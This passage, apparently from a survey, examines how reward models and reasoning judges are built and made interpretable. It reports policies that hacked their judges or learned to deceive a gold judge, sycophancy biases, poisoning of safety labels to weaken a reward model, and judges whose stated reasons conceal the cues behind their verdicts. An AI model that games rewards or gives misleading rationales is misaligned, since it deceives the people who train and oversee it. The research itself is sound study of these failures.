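The forecast also worked for three real replacements of the reward model, explaining 66% of the changes without refitting. It was less reliable at predicting quality. Wang, Zhang and colleagues used the same covariance to rank the six edits by their effect on the gap between proxy and gold scores. The predicted order was nearly perfect over steps 20 to 30, with a rank correlation of 0.94, but it had reversed by steps 160 to 200, with a correlation of −0.77. The order of the three real replacements did not reverse, so the reversal is not inevitable. All of these results come from one small policy and mostly one family of reward models.

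A short trial run would have misled a developer in the same way, because the order of the actual results at step 25 was also nearly the reverse of the order at step 200. The policies whose results differed most from the forecast gave answers full of headers, and their reward model had started to reward headers less. When the experimenters recalculated the covariance for such policies later in training, it had doubled in one setting and changed sign in another. They advise developers to track how far the policy has moved and to recompute the forecast from its current answers.

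## Making a scalar reward model readable

The covariance forecast works only for features that someone has thought to measure, such as length or headers. To find the others, a person has to be able to read the reward model. Developers can design the model so that its score breaks down into named parts, or they can try to describe a finished model. If they design it in parts, those parts make up the score, although their names may be wrong. If they describe a finished model, they also have to check that the description fits it.

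### Scores for named attributes

An ordinary reward model has one linear head. A multi-attribute reward model has several on the same hidden representation, each predicting a different mark, such as helpfulness, correctness or verbosity. Raters mark single answers on each attribute, and training minimises the squared error of the predictions:

$$\min\;\mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert W^{\top}h_{x,y}-\mathbf{m}\big\rVert^2$$

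Here $\mathbf{m}$ is the list of marks and each column of $W$ is one head. Reinforcement learning still needs a single number, so developers combine the marks. Take the patient who is sure of the wrong diagnosis, with invented marks out of 4:

| | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A (agrees with her) | 3.4 | 0.8 | 3.9 | 2.7 |
| Answer B (corrects her) | 3.0 | 3.5 | 3.4 | 3.3 |

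Anyone can see that B wins on correctness, but the weights matter as much as the marks. If correctness counted for 10% and the other two attributes for 45% each, A would win by 3.37 to 3.23. In ArmoRM, a 2024 reward model described in *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a small gating layer sets the weights. Developers train the attribute heads first, then train only the gating layer on preference pairs.

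Marks on several attributes cost more to collect than choices between two answers, so multi-attribute models usually have less data and rank answers less accurately. *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025; published at ICLR 2026) addresses this by training both kinds of head together on one shared language model. One head learns from preference pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss, and the others learn from attribute marks. The two datasets need not contain the same answers.

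Each kind of head improved the other. With a 2-billion-parameter base model and 40,000 comparisons, the preference head's accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, rose from 64.2 to 71.0. The attribute heads gained more. With a 7-billion-parameter base, their average rose from 66.0 to 79.9 on RewardBench and from 52.0 to 64.4 on RM-Bench, a harder test that varies the style of the answers. With learned weights, the 7-billion model scored 89.0 on RewardBench, against 88.8 for a 70-billion model trained on the same 20,000 attribute-marked examples. The smaller model also trained on the 40,000 comparisons, since the method is designed to use both kinds of data.

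They also tested the joint model under optimisation, using prompts from a different source than the reward model's training data. With the 2-billion-parameter base, a simple combination of two separately trained models did well in reinforcement learning but worse than an ordinary reward model in best-of-$n$ selection. The joint model's gold score kept rising under both methods. With the 7-billion-parameter base, neither the joint model nor the ordinary reward model showed clear over-optimisation, so this test can't show whether joint training prevents it. The best-of-$n$ test also stopped at 405 answers per prompt, compared with the 12,500 that Coste and colleagues used on their ensembles.

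In these tests the preference head alone did about as well as an average of all the heads. A developer could therefore train the policy on the preference score and keep the attribute marks for inspection. Zhang, Liu and colleagues support this with a theorem, which says that under certain conditions the average attribute mark $r_m$ can't fall too far below the preference score $r_s$:

$$r_m(x,y)\;\ge\; c\,r_s(x,y)-\varepsilon$$

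The guarantee is limited because the conditions make $c$ non-negative but still allow it to be tiny. The bound also applies to an average, so answer A's coherence can make up for its wrong diagnosis. It covers only predicted marks, which carry over any mistakes the raters made.

The name "correctness" describes what the raters were asked to judge, but the way the head computes a score of 0.8 is as hard to interpret as any other dot product.

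### Building the score from sparse features

A sparse autoencoder tries to break the hidden representation itself into readable pieces. The individual numbers in a representation seldom mean anything alone, because the model uses each of them for many unrelated things. The autoencoder rewrites the list as a much longer one in which almost every entry is zero:

1. Run a large amount of text through a language model and record the hidden representation $h$, a list of $d$ numbers, at one layer.
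2. Multiply it by a learned matrix, the encoder, to get $M$ numbers, where $M$ is much larger than $d$. Each of the $M$ positions is called a feature.
3. Keep the $k$ largest values and set the rest to zero.
4. Multiply the result by a second matrix, the decoder, to rebuild the original representation.
5. Adjust both matrices to make the rebuilt version closer to the original.

In symbols, with a learned offset $b$:

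$$z=\mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(h-b)\big),\qquad \hat h=W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z+b,\qquad \text{loss}=\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2$$

Because the autoencoder can use only $k$ features for each text, it does best if each feature stands for something that recurs, such as legal language or an apology. The loss doesn't measure meaning, so to find out what a feature stands for, researchers collect the passages that activate it and have a person or a language model describe what they have in common. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) treats the features as linear probes without known labels and warns that the list of features may not be exhaustive.

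Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, put one of these inside a reward model, which they call SARM. They trained the autoencoder on the middle layer of a Llama 3 model, using only the last token of each text sequence, because they wanted features of whole passages. They then threw away the layers above and the decoder, froze the encoder, and attached a linear head to the features. Finally they trained the head and the remaining lower layers on about 80,000 preference pairs with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. The score is

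$$r(x,y)=\sum_{i=1}^{M} w_i\,z_i,$$

where $z_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ and $w_i$ its weight. Suppose that three features are active for answer B: "names a specific condition" at strength 2.0 with weight 0.4, "states uncertainty" at 1.5 with weight 0.2, and "contradicts the user" at 1.0 with weight −0.3. The score is 0.8 + 0.3 − 0.3 = 0.8, and a developer who dislikes the last term can set its weight to zero. The real sums are longer. The version built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama has 65,536 features, of which up to 192 are active at once.

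GPT-4o wrote the labels for the real features:

| Label | Weight | One of the passages that activate it |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations and programming | +0.00080 | A boxed final answer to a chemistry problem |
| Ethical considerations | +0.00071 | An invitation to ask further questions |
| Derogatory and offensive | −0.00083 | A joke about nationalities in a bar |
| Harmful actions and advice | −0.00088 | Advice to delete evidence of hacking |

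To test whether they could control the reward model, the researchers multiplied the weight of one safety feature by a constant. This raised the scores of preferred answers to safety prompts and hardly changed other scores.

What does this cost in accuracy? The comparison is on RewardBench 2, a later version of RewardBench:

| Model | Parameters | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama-8B, an ordinary reward model | 7.5 billion | 71.8 |
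| SARM on the 8-billion Llama | 4.3 billion | 73.6 |
| The same, with an untrained encoder | 4.3 billion | 68.4 |
| SARM on the 3-billion Llama, deeper layer | 2.7 billion | 64.2 |
| SARM on the 3-billion Llama, middle layer | 2.0 billion | 62.5 |

At the larger size, making the reward model readable did not visibly lower its overall score. SARM, with about half the parameters, scored 1.8 points higher than Skywork, and the untrained encoder did worse, so the gain didn't come from the extra layer alone. But the Skywork score comes from a public leaderboard, not a matched training run. When Zhang, Shi and colleagues varied the number of features on the smaller Llama, the overall score ranged between 62.5 and 63.9 with no clear pattern, so a lead of 1.8 is not large. SARM also scored lower on safety (91.3 against 94.2) and factuality (68.5 against 69.7). The comparison includes no ordinary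 reward model for the smaller Llama, so the effect on performance at that size is unknown.

*UNMASK* (2026) searched RewardBench 2 for surface cues that identify the preferred answer. In the Focus category, where SARM scored 96.0, nine of the ten strongest cues were features such as length and formatting. In the safety category, an apologetic refusal was nearly enough to identify the preferred answer. An ordinary reward model can exploit these cues too, so they don't explain SARM's lead, but they make a high score from either model less impressive. The benchmark results also all come from ranking fixed answers, so they don't show how robust SARM would be when a policy optimises against it.

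Other designs make different compromises. *SparseRM* (2025) selects the features that best separate preferred from rejected answers and feeds them to a small neural network, so their contributions no longer simply add up. *IR³* (2026) keeps the sum but has to deal with reconstruction error, which SARM avoids by never rebuilding the representation. If $u$ is the head of an existing reward model and $f_i$ the decoder's direction for feature $i$, then

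$$\langle u,h\rangle=\sum_i z_i\,\langle u,f_i\rangle+\langle u,b\rangle+\langle u,h-\hat h\rangle.$$

The last term is the part of the score that no feature accounts for. *IR³* adds a penalty on this term when training the autoencoder.

### A rubric that imitates the reward model

Most reward models already in use have no readable parts. For these, OpenAI researchers published a method called ARGO (Automated Rubric Grader Optimization) in March 2026. Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, search for a rubric that makes a judge choose as the reward model does. The judge is a reasoning model that never changes. Only the rubric in its prompt does:

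$$\min_{\text{rubric}}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,y_1,y_2}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_{\mathrm{RM}}(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)\,\big\|\,P_{\mathrm{judge}}(y_1\succ y_2\mid x,\text{rubric})\big)\Big]$$

The divergence here compares two probabilities for the same pair. If the reward model gives answer B an 82% chance of being preferred and the judge gives it 60%, the divergence is 0.11. If the judge gives it 30%, the divergence is 0.58.

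No one can take the gradient of a paragraph in the usual way, so they train another language model, the rubric writer, by reinforcement learning. Each round has four steps:

1. The rubric writer produces candidate rubrics, each with criteria, descriptions and a scoring scheme.
2. The judge applies each rubric to a set of answer pairs, and the rubric's score is how closely the judge's preferences match the reward model's.
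3. An update makes the writer more likely to produce rubrics like the high-scoring ones.
4. The system reviews the latest attempts and rewrites the writer's prompt to include what worked and what didn't.

The researchers applied ARGO to two reward models. One was trained on comparisons made by people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users (population A), the other on comparisons made by experts who knew OpenAI's policies better (population B). The population A rubric puts concrete deliverables above accuracy and describes them as "highly valued even if minor inaccuracies". It also rewards accepting the user's premise and confirming the user's view in a confident tone. Answer A in the patient's case fits this description. The population B rubric penalises invented specifics, long menus of options and claims to have taken actions that the model can't take. The two groups also saw different prompts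 and answers, so some of the difference between the rubrics may come from what they compared.

A third reward model was trained on people's judgements of web pages. Its rubric gave the most weight to content, layout and typography, and the model did score an attractive page with broken buttons higher than a plainer one.

For population A, the rubrics reached about 76% accuracy on held-out pairs when ARGO trained on the reward model's labels, and about 64% when it trained on the users' own choices. Sodhi and colleagues think the reward model's labels worked better because the reward model smooths out noise in the choices. They don't say whether they scored both sets of rubrics against the same labels. If they scored the second set against the users' choices, 64% may be close to the best possible, because human annotators often disagree with each other.

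The 76% matters more to an auditor, because the judge and the reward model still disagree on about a quarter of the pairs. Guessing would match half the pairs, so the rubric gets roughly halfway from chance to perfect agreement. The agreement rate doesn't show why the remaining pairs don't match. They could be close calls, where the reward model itself is near 50%, in which case the rubric misses little, or the reward model could be following some rule that the rubric leaves out.

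Suppose the reward model gives a large bonus to medical answers that mention a famous hospital, and that this bonus determines which answer scores higher in 2% of the pairs. A rubric that omits the bonus loses at most two points of agreement, so ARGO may not find it. But a policy trained on the reward model would soon mention famous hospitals in every medical answer, because each mention raises its reward. An auditor can therefore use the rubric to list suspected flaws in the reward model, but can't rule out flaws that the rubric doesn't show.

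The criteria that do appear also need checking. The judge has its own biases and would presumably favour accurate answers even without a rubric, so some of the agreement may not come from the written criteria. Two quite different rubrics could also reach the same 76%. The direct check is to change the behaviour a criterion describes and see whether the reward model's score changes, as He and colleagues did with their explanations.

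### Safety features and the data behind them

*SAFER* uses sparse autoencoders to read a finished reward model and to find out which training examples shaped it. The experimenters trained reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 safety comparisons, and then trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features on the models' activations. To find the features that matter for safety, they added up each feature's activation over all preferred answers ($a_i^+$) and all rejected ones ($a_i^-$) and calculated

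$$s_i=\frac{a_i^+-a_i^-}{a_i^++a_i^-+C},$$

where the constant $C$ stops rarely active features from getting extreme scores. GPT-4o then rated the top features for relevance to safety from 1 to 5. Thirty-two features got a 5.

These features gave every training pair a score for how much more safety-related activity its preferred answer showed than its rejected one. If the features are real, the pairs that they single out should have an unusually large effect on a newly trained reward model. The experimenters tested this in both directions, by corrupting labels (poisoning) and by removing the pairs that the features marked as least useful (denoising). The figures are for the 1-billion model, as accuracy on the safety and chat parts of RewardBench:

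| Change to the training data | Safety | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3 | 89.4 |
| 5% of labels corrupted, at random | 92.8 | 84.1 |
| 5% corrupted, chosen by reward gap | 77.7 | 57.5 |
| 5% corrupted, chosen by safety features | 71.8 | 91.3 |
| 4% of pairs removed, at random | 93.0 | 91.1 |
| 4% removed, chosen by reward gap | 92.8 | 88.8 |
| 4% removed, chosen by safety features | 94.2 | 90.8 |

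Corruption guided by the features damaged safety accuracy the most and did not reduce chat accuracy. Corrupting only 0.5% of the labels, about 500 pairs, lowered safety accuracy to 83.1. Testing such a model only on general conversation would not reveal the damage.

Denoising helped much less than poisoning hurt. The best gains were 1.9 points for the 1-billion-parameter model and 1.6 for the 3-billion-parameter one, both with 4% of the pairs removed. Removing more pairs gave slightly smaller gains. The gains may have been small only because the datasets had few bad pairs to begin with.

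The tests are good evidence that the 32 features together track something reward models learn from safety data, but weaker evidence of what any one feature means. The highest-ranked feature, number 1472, got a safety rating of 5 and was labelled as capturing content that engages in or promotes harmful or discriminatory material. Yet its $s_i$ is +0.59, so it is much more active in the *preferred* answers, probably because refusals tend to name the thing they refuse. If so, the label is right about the subject but wrong that the content promotes it, and someone who trusted the label and lowered the feature's weight would be penalising refusals.

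### Probing for preference dimensions

Another approach starts with chosen concepts and looks for them in the model. In *Probing Preference Representations*, Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026) introduce MRMBench, a benchmark that tests whether a reward model's hidden representation contains information about six dimensions: harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. For each dimension, they freeze the reward model and train a linear classifier on its final representation to predict human ratings. High accuracy means that the representation contains information about that dimension.

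The best reward model on the easier version started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model, and averaged 79.6%, compared with 75.2% for a baseline reward model that started from the same chat model. No model scored highest on every dimension. Five reward models with 2 to 8 billion parameters all scored exactly 90.9% on complexity, which is suspicious because it could happen if each classifier had learned to always give the most common answer.

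Even a perfect probe would show only that the hidden representation $h$ contains the information, not that the information affects the score. The score $\langle u,h\rangle$ depends only on the component of $h$ along $u$. If correctness is encoded in a direction orthogonal to $u$, a probe can read it perfectly even though it has no effect on the score. A reward model could therefore give a wrong answer the higher score even when $h$ encodes that the answer is wrong.

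Wang, Huo and colleagues use a second method, inference-time probing, to try to identify what the model uses. They group labelled examples into clusters for each dimension and measure how far a new answer's representation is from the centre of each cluster. They argue that a short distance means the reward relies on that dimension. This seems doubtful, since a refusal to discuss explosives will be close to other answers about dangerous subjects however the reward head uses the representation.

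The distance is useful for detecting unfamiliar answers, even if the interpretation is wrong. In a reinforcement learning run, the researchers ignored every answer that was too far from all the cluster centres, because they expected the reward model to be less reliable there. The resulting policy beat the starting policy in 62.5% of comparisons judged by GPT-4, compared with about 57% for standard training and 54.3% when they discarded the same number of answers at random.

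Across ten reward models, MRMBench accuracy also correlated with the trained policy's win rate, at above 0.8 on every dimension. The models differed mainly in how much preference data they were trained on, from 50,000 to 400,000 comparisons, and more data would probably improve both accuracy and win rate.

### Labels that fit the wrong thing

All the feature-based methods depend on features being named correctly, usually by a language model that has looked at a handful of passages. *SAFER* reports that GPT-4o and human annotators gave identical safety ratings to more than 80% of 500 features, and never differed by more than two points. This supports using GPT-4o in place of people, but both saw the same passages, so both could be wrong about what a feature responds to elsewhere. SARM's "ethical considerations" feature responds to an invitation to ask more questions, which is a polite formula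 unrelated to ethics. Zhang, Shi and colleagues acknowledge that some features have unclear meanings and that features are not guaranteed to match human concepts.

A label can also fit every passage and still miss the cause. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) sorted 2,000 machine-written solutions into good and bad reasoning by the reward each had received. They trained an autoencoder on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B as it processed these solutions, then looked for features that separated the two groups. The best features appeared to separate them very well, with a silhouette score of 0.79, where a score near 0 means the groups overlap and 1 means they are perfectly distinct. The score over all 16,384 features was 0.005.

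It would have been easy to announce a set of "reasoning features". Instead they checked whether something simpler could explain the result:

- A classifier that only counted words and short phrases could tell good from bad with an AUC of 0.83, or 0.75 on held-out texts. (AUC is the chance of ranking a random good example above a random bad one, so guessing gives 0.5.)
- Three facts about form reached 0.70: the text's length, whether the reasoning section was closed, and whether there was a boxed answer. Of the good solutions 99% had a boxed answer, against 69% of the bad ones.
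- A general-purpose autoencoder, trained on ordinary text, did not separate the groups at all.

They conclude that the features mostly reflected whether a solution was complete. The silhouette score was high partly because they chose features that separated the texts and then measured the separation on those same texts.

This was a small study with single training runs, and the 0.70 has an uncertainty of 0.20. It also used activations from a language model, not a reward model, on texts sorted by reward. Still, the same danger applies to any method that picks features because they differ between good and bad answers. SARM's "calculations and programming" feature, which has a positive weight, also responds to boxed answers. The feature may reward mathematical competence or just the appearance of a finished solution, but in either case a policy trained on it would learn to box its answers.

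### From finding a bias to removing it

Even if the label is right and the bias is real, it remains unclear whether editing a criterion out of a rubric produces a better policy. Sodhi and colleagues list this question as future work.

Some evidence supports the intermediate step of correcting the reward model. He and colleagues generated explanations for 50 answer pairs, kept those that passed their counterfactual tests, and grouped them into six suspected biases. These included redundant elaboration, prestigious-sounding language and "quantified uncertainty", which presumably means expressing doubt in numbers. Fine-tuning on data targeting these biases improved three reward models on two tests of bias and largely preserved their general ability.

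Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) avoided retraining in *SteerRM*. They compared 500 answers in Markdown with the same answers in plain text, found the ten autoencoder features that responded most consistently to the difference, and set those features to zero whenever the reward model scored an answer. Across six reward models, accuracy rose by an average of 7.3 points on the hardest part of RM-Bench, where formatting tends to favour the wrong answer.

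Their autoencoders were trained on the base model's activations, though, and reconstructed the reward models' activations poorly beyond the tenth layer. Even in the first ten layers, replacing the activations with their reconstructions shifted the score by 0.65 to 1.14 with no features removed. Formatting was a convenient target because most of its features are in the first few layers. Agreement with a mistaken patient is probably represented deeper, since it depends on meaning.

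Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, found biases towards length, sycophancy and overconfidence in five high-quality reward models, despite years of work on all three. They reduced some biases with a simple linear correction to the models' internals, but not others. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) reports that autoencoder features that are easier to interpret are not necessarily more useful for steering a model.

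These corrections have not been tested on a trained policy, and the forecasting experiments showed how much can change between the reward model and the policy. For ARGO, Sodhi and colleagues propose editing the rubric, training a policy against the judge that uses it, and measuring both the intended change in behaviour and any new failures. For population A, that would mean removing the preference for accepting the user's premise, then checking whether the new policy corrects the patient and whether it has started to contradict patients who are right.

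## Judges trained to reason before scoring

The methods in the previous section attach words to a score that a model computed without any. A judge generates the words itself. In the case of the patient who is sure of the wrong diagnosis, a judge might write that answer A accepts her diagnosis although two of her symptoms don't fit it, and then give A 3 points out of 9. Researchers also call a judge trained for this job a generative reward model, and they often count interpretability among its advantages because anyone can read its output. Song, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IRPM*, make this claim and describe such a judge as generating a critique $c$ and then a score $s$:

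$$p(c,s\mid x,y)=p(c\mid x,y)\;p(s\mid x,y,c)$$

The judge generates the score after the critique, so the score can depend on it. But the score is also conditioned on the prompt $x$ and the answer $y$, so it can also depend on something in the answer that the critique never mentions.

### Imitation, then reinforcement learning

The usual way to train a reasoning judge starts from a stronger judge. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, did it in two stages. First the stronger judge scored a large number of answers and wrote out its reasoning, and a smaller model learned to reproduce both the reasoning and the score. In the second stage the smaller model wrote its own reasoning, and reinforcement learning made it more likely to reason in ways that ended near the stronger judge's score. Scores ran from 0 to 9. If $s$ is the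 reference score and $\hat s$ the predicted one, the reward was

$$r(s,\hat s)=\begin{cases}-1 & \text{if } \hat s \text{ is not a valid score}\\[4pt] \dfrac{81-(\hat s-s)^2}{81} & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where 81 is the largest possible squared error. For a true score of 7 and a predicted 5, the reward is $(81-4)/81$, or about 0.951. A perfect prediction would earn 1, and even a prediction of 0 would earn 0.395.

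The judge can learn even from these small differences because the training algorithm, GRPO, divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group. If seven of eight attempts at the same judgment predict 5 and one correctly predicts 7, the correct attempt gets an advantage of +2.65 and the others get −0.38 each. The squared error also encourages hedging. A judge that can't tell whether the reference score is 3 or 9 earns 0.889 by predicting 6 and only 0.778 on average by predicting 9.

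The main effect of the second stage, reinforcement learning, was to reduce malformed judgments. After imitation alone, 5% to 10% of judgments were malformed, for example because the text repeated itself and never stopped. After the second stage, less than 1% were.

Song and colleagues train a judge without a stronger one to copy, using only pairs of answers labelled with a human preference. The judge scores each answer several times, writing a new critique each time. In one version of the reward, an attempt at scoring the preferred answer is rewarded by the share of the other answer's scores that are lower, and an attempt at scoring the rejected answer by the share that are higher. Suppose people preferred answer B, and the judge gives B 8, 7, 6 and 8 and answer A 5, 7, 4 and 6. The attempt that gave B a 7 gets a reward of ¾, because three of A's four scores are lower. The attempt that gave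 A a 7 gets ½, because two of B's four scores are higher. Training on about 21,000 comparisons produced judges that scored 2.8% higher on average across three benchmarks than earlier judges that score one answer at a time.

Both rewards depend on the score alone, apart from a penalty for bad formatting. If a false critique precedes an accurate score, training makes that critique more likely too. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tried to correct this in *Echo-N1*, a company report on a companion chatbot. They multiplied the reward for a correct verdict by a mark between 0 and 1 for the reasoning, based partly on how many expected steps it contained. With this mark, the judge's accuracy on held-out data kept improving. Without it, the judge's reward soon levelled off and its held-out accuracy then fell. Even with the mark, a judge can write down an expected step without using it to reach its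 verdict.

### Policies trained on reasoning judges

Most earlier work had tested reasoning judges on fixed sets of answers. Liu and colleagues studied what happens when a policy trains against one, using the design Gao and colleagues had used for scalar reward models. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model whose reasoning they could read and copy. It scored answers from a public preference dataset, which gave them about 164,000 training examples. They trained judges from Alibaba's Qwen3 models, which can run with or without reasoning. The non-reasoning judges had 1.7 to 14 billion parameters and learned to output only the score. The reasoning judges went through both stages and had at most 8 billion parameters because of the cost.

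The trained judges agreed with the gold judge similarly well on 738 held-out examples. Krippendorff's alpha measures this agreement, scaled here so that 100 is perfect and 0 is chance level. Training raised the non-reasoning judge with 14 billion parameters from 41.7 to 87.8. The reasoning judges with 4 and 8 billion parameters reached 85.9 and 89.3.

Three policies, each with 4 to 8 billion parameters, were then trained against these judges for up to 1,200 steps. The reward was the judge's expected score, so a judge that assigned 60% probability to a score of 7 and 40% to a score of 8 would give a reward of 7.4.

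Every policy trained on a non-reasoning judge hacked it. Most ended with the highest possible score from their own judge while their gold score collapsed. Larger judges delayed the collapse and raised the peak gold score, much as Gao and colleagues found with larger reward models. A KL penalty didn't prevent the collapse.

The gold scores of policies trained on the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then sharply. The 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge was too weak to produce this improvement, and policies trained on it got worse, though less so than those trained on its non-reasoning counterpart. On the usual graph of proxy and gold scores, the larger reasoning judges would appear to have solved over-optimisation.

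### When the gold judge is wrong

Liu and colleagues then inspected 100 answers from the policy that started as Llama-3.1-8B and was trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge. The policy had learned to produce answers that deceived the gold judge, and it did so consistently across these examples. In one case, a user had asked for at least 350 words on which habits a person should change to become successful. The policy did not write the essay, but the gold judge scored its answer 9. The judge's instructions already contained a rule against manipulative answers, because early trials had produced some. Liu and colleagues rewrote the instructions several more times to target this behaviour, but the gold judge still failed to detect it.

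The deception also worked on a judge that had played no part in the training. Arena-Hard-V2 is a public benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. The figures below are scores in per cent:

| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.4 | 86.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B trained on a pairwise reasoning judge | 90.8 | 86.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B trained on the 4-billion reasoning judge | 89.6 | 39.1 |
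| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2 | 55.9 |
| o4-mini (high effort) | 79.8 | 81.2 |

The benchmark uses different prompts and compares answers in pairs, so this was a real transfer, but the two Qwen policies trained on the single-answer judges did less well there. GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b come from the same developer, so they may share a weakness that another company's model would not have.

A high gold score is normally evidence that a policy's answers are good, because there is no particular reason for a policy that exploits the proxy's flaws to exploit the gold judge's flaws as well. This argument is weaker when the proxy has learned to imitate the gold judge, here gpt-oss-120b. The proxy has probably learned that model's mistakes along with its reasoning, so an answer that the proxy overrates has a good chance of being overrated by gpt-oss-120b too.

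A falling gold score is still evidence that answers are getting worse, because nothing in training pushes a policy towards answers that the gold judge underrates. The finding that policies hacked the non-reasoning judges therefore stands. But a rising gold score could come from better answers or from more successful deception of the gold judge, and the sudden jump after step 700 was a reason to suspect deception. Telling the two apart requires reading the answers or using an evaluator with different weaknesses.

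The earlier results on ensembles and cautious updates also depend on gold evaluators. They are less exposed to this problem because their proxies were trained only on the gold model's preferences, not on any reasoning. The non-reasoning judges here were also trained on scores alone, and the policies that hacked them did not fool the gold judge.

### Reasoning traces, rubrics and length

Liu and colleagues varied how they trained the judges to find out which part of the recipe mattered:

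| Judge | Agreement with gold | Policies trained on it |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Hacked the judge |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics from the gold judge | 89.7 | Hacked the judge |
| 4B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 85.1 | Hacked the judge |
| 8B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Hacked the judge |
| 4B, reasoning, imitation first | 85.9 | High gold scores |
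| 8B, reasoning, imitation first | 89.3 | High gold scores |

The 8-billion-parameter judge trained without imitation and the 4-billion-parameter judge trained with it agreed with the gold judge almost equally often, but the policies trained on them had opposite outcomes. The judge with the highest agreement was hacked. The gold judge had also written a separate rubric for each prompt. These rubrics raised an untrained 14-billion-parameter judge's agreement from 41.7 to 60.9, but they were no substitute for examples of the gold judge's reasoning.

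*Echo-N1* contains a similar warning about static tests. It describes two judges trained to tell human-written messages from machine-written ones. One saw only the message and was right 90.8% of the time on the test set. The other also saw the conversation and was right 89.5% of the time. On a set of strange messages that had fooled earlier judges, the first scored 90.6% and the second only 31.3%. Yet only the second was usable for training. The first led to severe reward hacking, in which the policy wrote messages that sounded natural but made no sense in context.

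The length of the reasoning also mattered. Liu and colleagues had the gold judge reason briefly, moderately or at length, and trained an 8-billion-parameter judge on each kind of reasoning. These judges wrote 43, 200 and 982 tokens on average and reached agreement of 79.9, 86.0 and 89.3, respectively. Policies hacked the judge trained on brief reasoning most severely. Policies trained with the moderate-reasoning judge did better, especially one of the Qwen policies, but on average their gold scores were lower than those of policies trained with the longest-reasoning judge.

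Liu and colleagues conclude that access to the gold judge's reasoning and enough reasoning effort are essential for training strong policies, where "strong" means rated highly by the gold judge. The same ablations also fit another explanation, in which imitating long reasoning produces a closer copy of the gold judge, and a policy trained against a closer copy learns to deceive the gold judge. The experiments can't distinguish between these explanations because all the results come from the gold judge.

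### The compute bill

Unlike a scalar reward model, a reasoning judge generates about a thousand tokens before it scores an answer, and it does so for every answer that the policy produces in training. Liu and colleagues' figures, converted into hours on a single Nvidia A100 chip, come to roughly the following:

| Step | Hardware and time | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: imitation | 8 chips, 10 hours per pass over the data, 2–3 passes | 160–240 |
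| Judge: reinforcement learning | 32 chips, 20 hours per 100 steps, 100–200 steps | 640–1,280 |
| Policy: reinforcement learning | 32 chips, 120 hours | 3,840 |
| Running the judge meanwhile | 32 chips, 120 hours | 3,840 |

Running the judge for one policy cost more than training it, and it doubled the price of the policy's own training.

Pairwise judges need even more compute. Scoring eight answers to a prompt takes eight judgments, but comparing every pair takes 28, and the number grows with the square of the group size. Liu and colleagues found that training with a pairwise judge took about six times as long on the same hardware. Song and colleagues set out to avoid this extra compute by learning single-answer scores from pairwise preferences.

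Reasoning judges aren't always more accurate, despite their higher cost. In *Echo-N1*, a scalar reward model picked the more empathetic answer in 98.0% of familiar cases and 78.3% of unfamiliar ones, compared with 93.3% and 69.0% for a 32-billion-parameter reasoning judge. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the judge, which had to choose correctly with the two answers in both orders.

### Testing whether the reasons produced the verdict

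Reasoning before scoring takes extra computation and gives the developer a rationale to read, but it is unclear whether that rationale explains the score. Asking the judge can't settle this, because its answer would be another rationale. Instead, a developer can keep both answers the same, change a cue that shouldn't matter, and check how the verdict and the rationale each respond.

Suppose a judge prefers answer B to answer A, and is then shown the same answers with a note that a senior physician wrote A. If the verdict switches to A and the rationale mentions the physician, the judge is biased but its rationale discloses the bias. If the verdict switches and the rationale praises A's clarity, the rationale gives a false account of the verdict, because A was just as clear before the note was added. If the verdict doesn't change, the test rules out reliance on this cue but not on others.

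Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, write a stricter version of the requirement. With the texts $X$ held fixed, a change in the cue $C$ should alter neither the verdict $r$ nor any measurable property $\phi$ of the explanation $e$:

$$\Pr(r\mid X,C)=\Pr(r\mid X),\qquad \mathbb{E}[\phi(e)\mid X,C]=\mathbb{E}[\phi(e)\mid X]$$

The paper calls this cue invariance and describes it as necessary but not sufficient for reliable explanations. Cue invariance isn't quite the same as faithfulness, since a judge that said "I preferred A because a physician wrote it" would violate both conditions while telling the truth.

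### Labels that moved verdicts

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, ran the simplest form of the experiment on six models, including GPT-4o and Claude-3-Haiku. Each judge compared pairs of answers to factual questions or pairs of short stories, with 100 pairs per condition. The researchers added invented labels after the texts, for instance dating one to 1950 and the other to 2025, and then swapped the labels. They measured how much the swap changed the rate at which the judge chose the first text, and how often the judge's stated reason mentioned the label.

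| Judge and texts | Labels swapped | Shift in verdicts (points) | Reasons mentioning the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-3-Haiku, stories | New or old | 71 | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B, stories | Educated or uneducated author | 74 | 13% |
| GPT-4o, factual answers | New or old | 30 | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B, factual answers | New or old | 32 | 57% |
| Qwen3-235B, factual answers | Black or white author | −3 | 46% |

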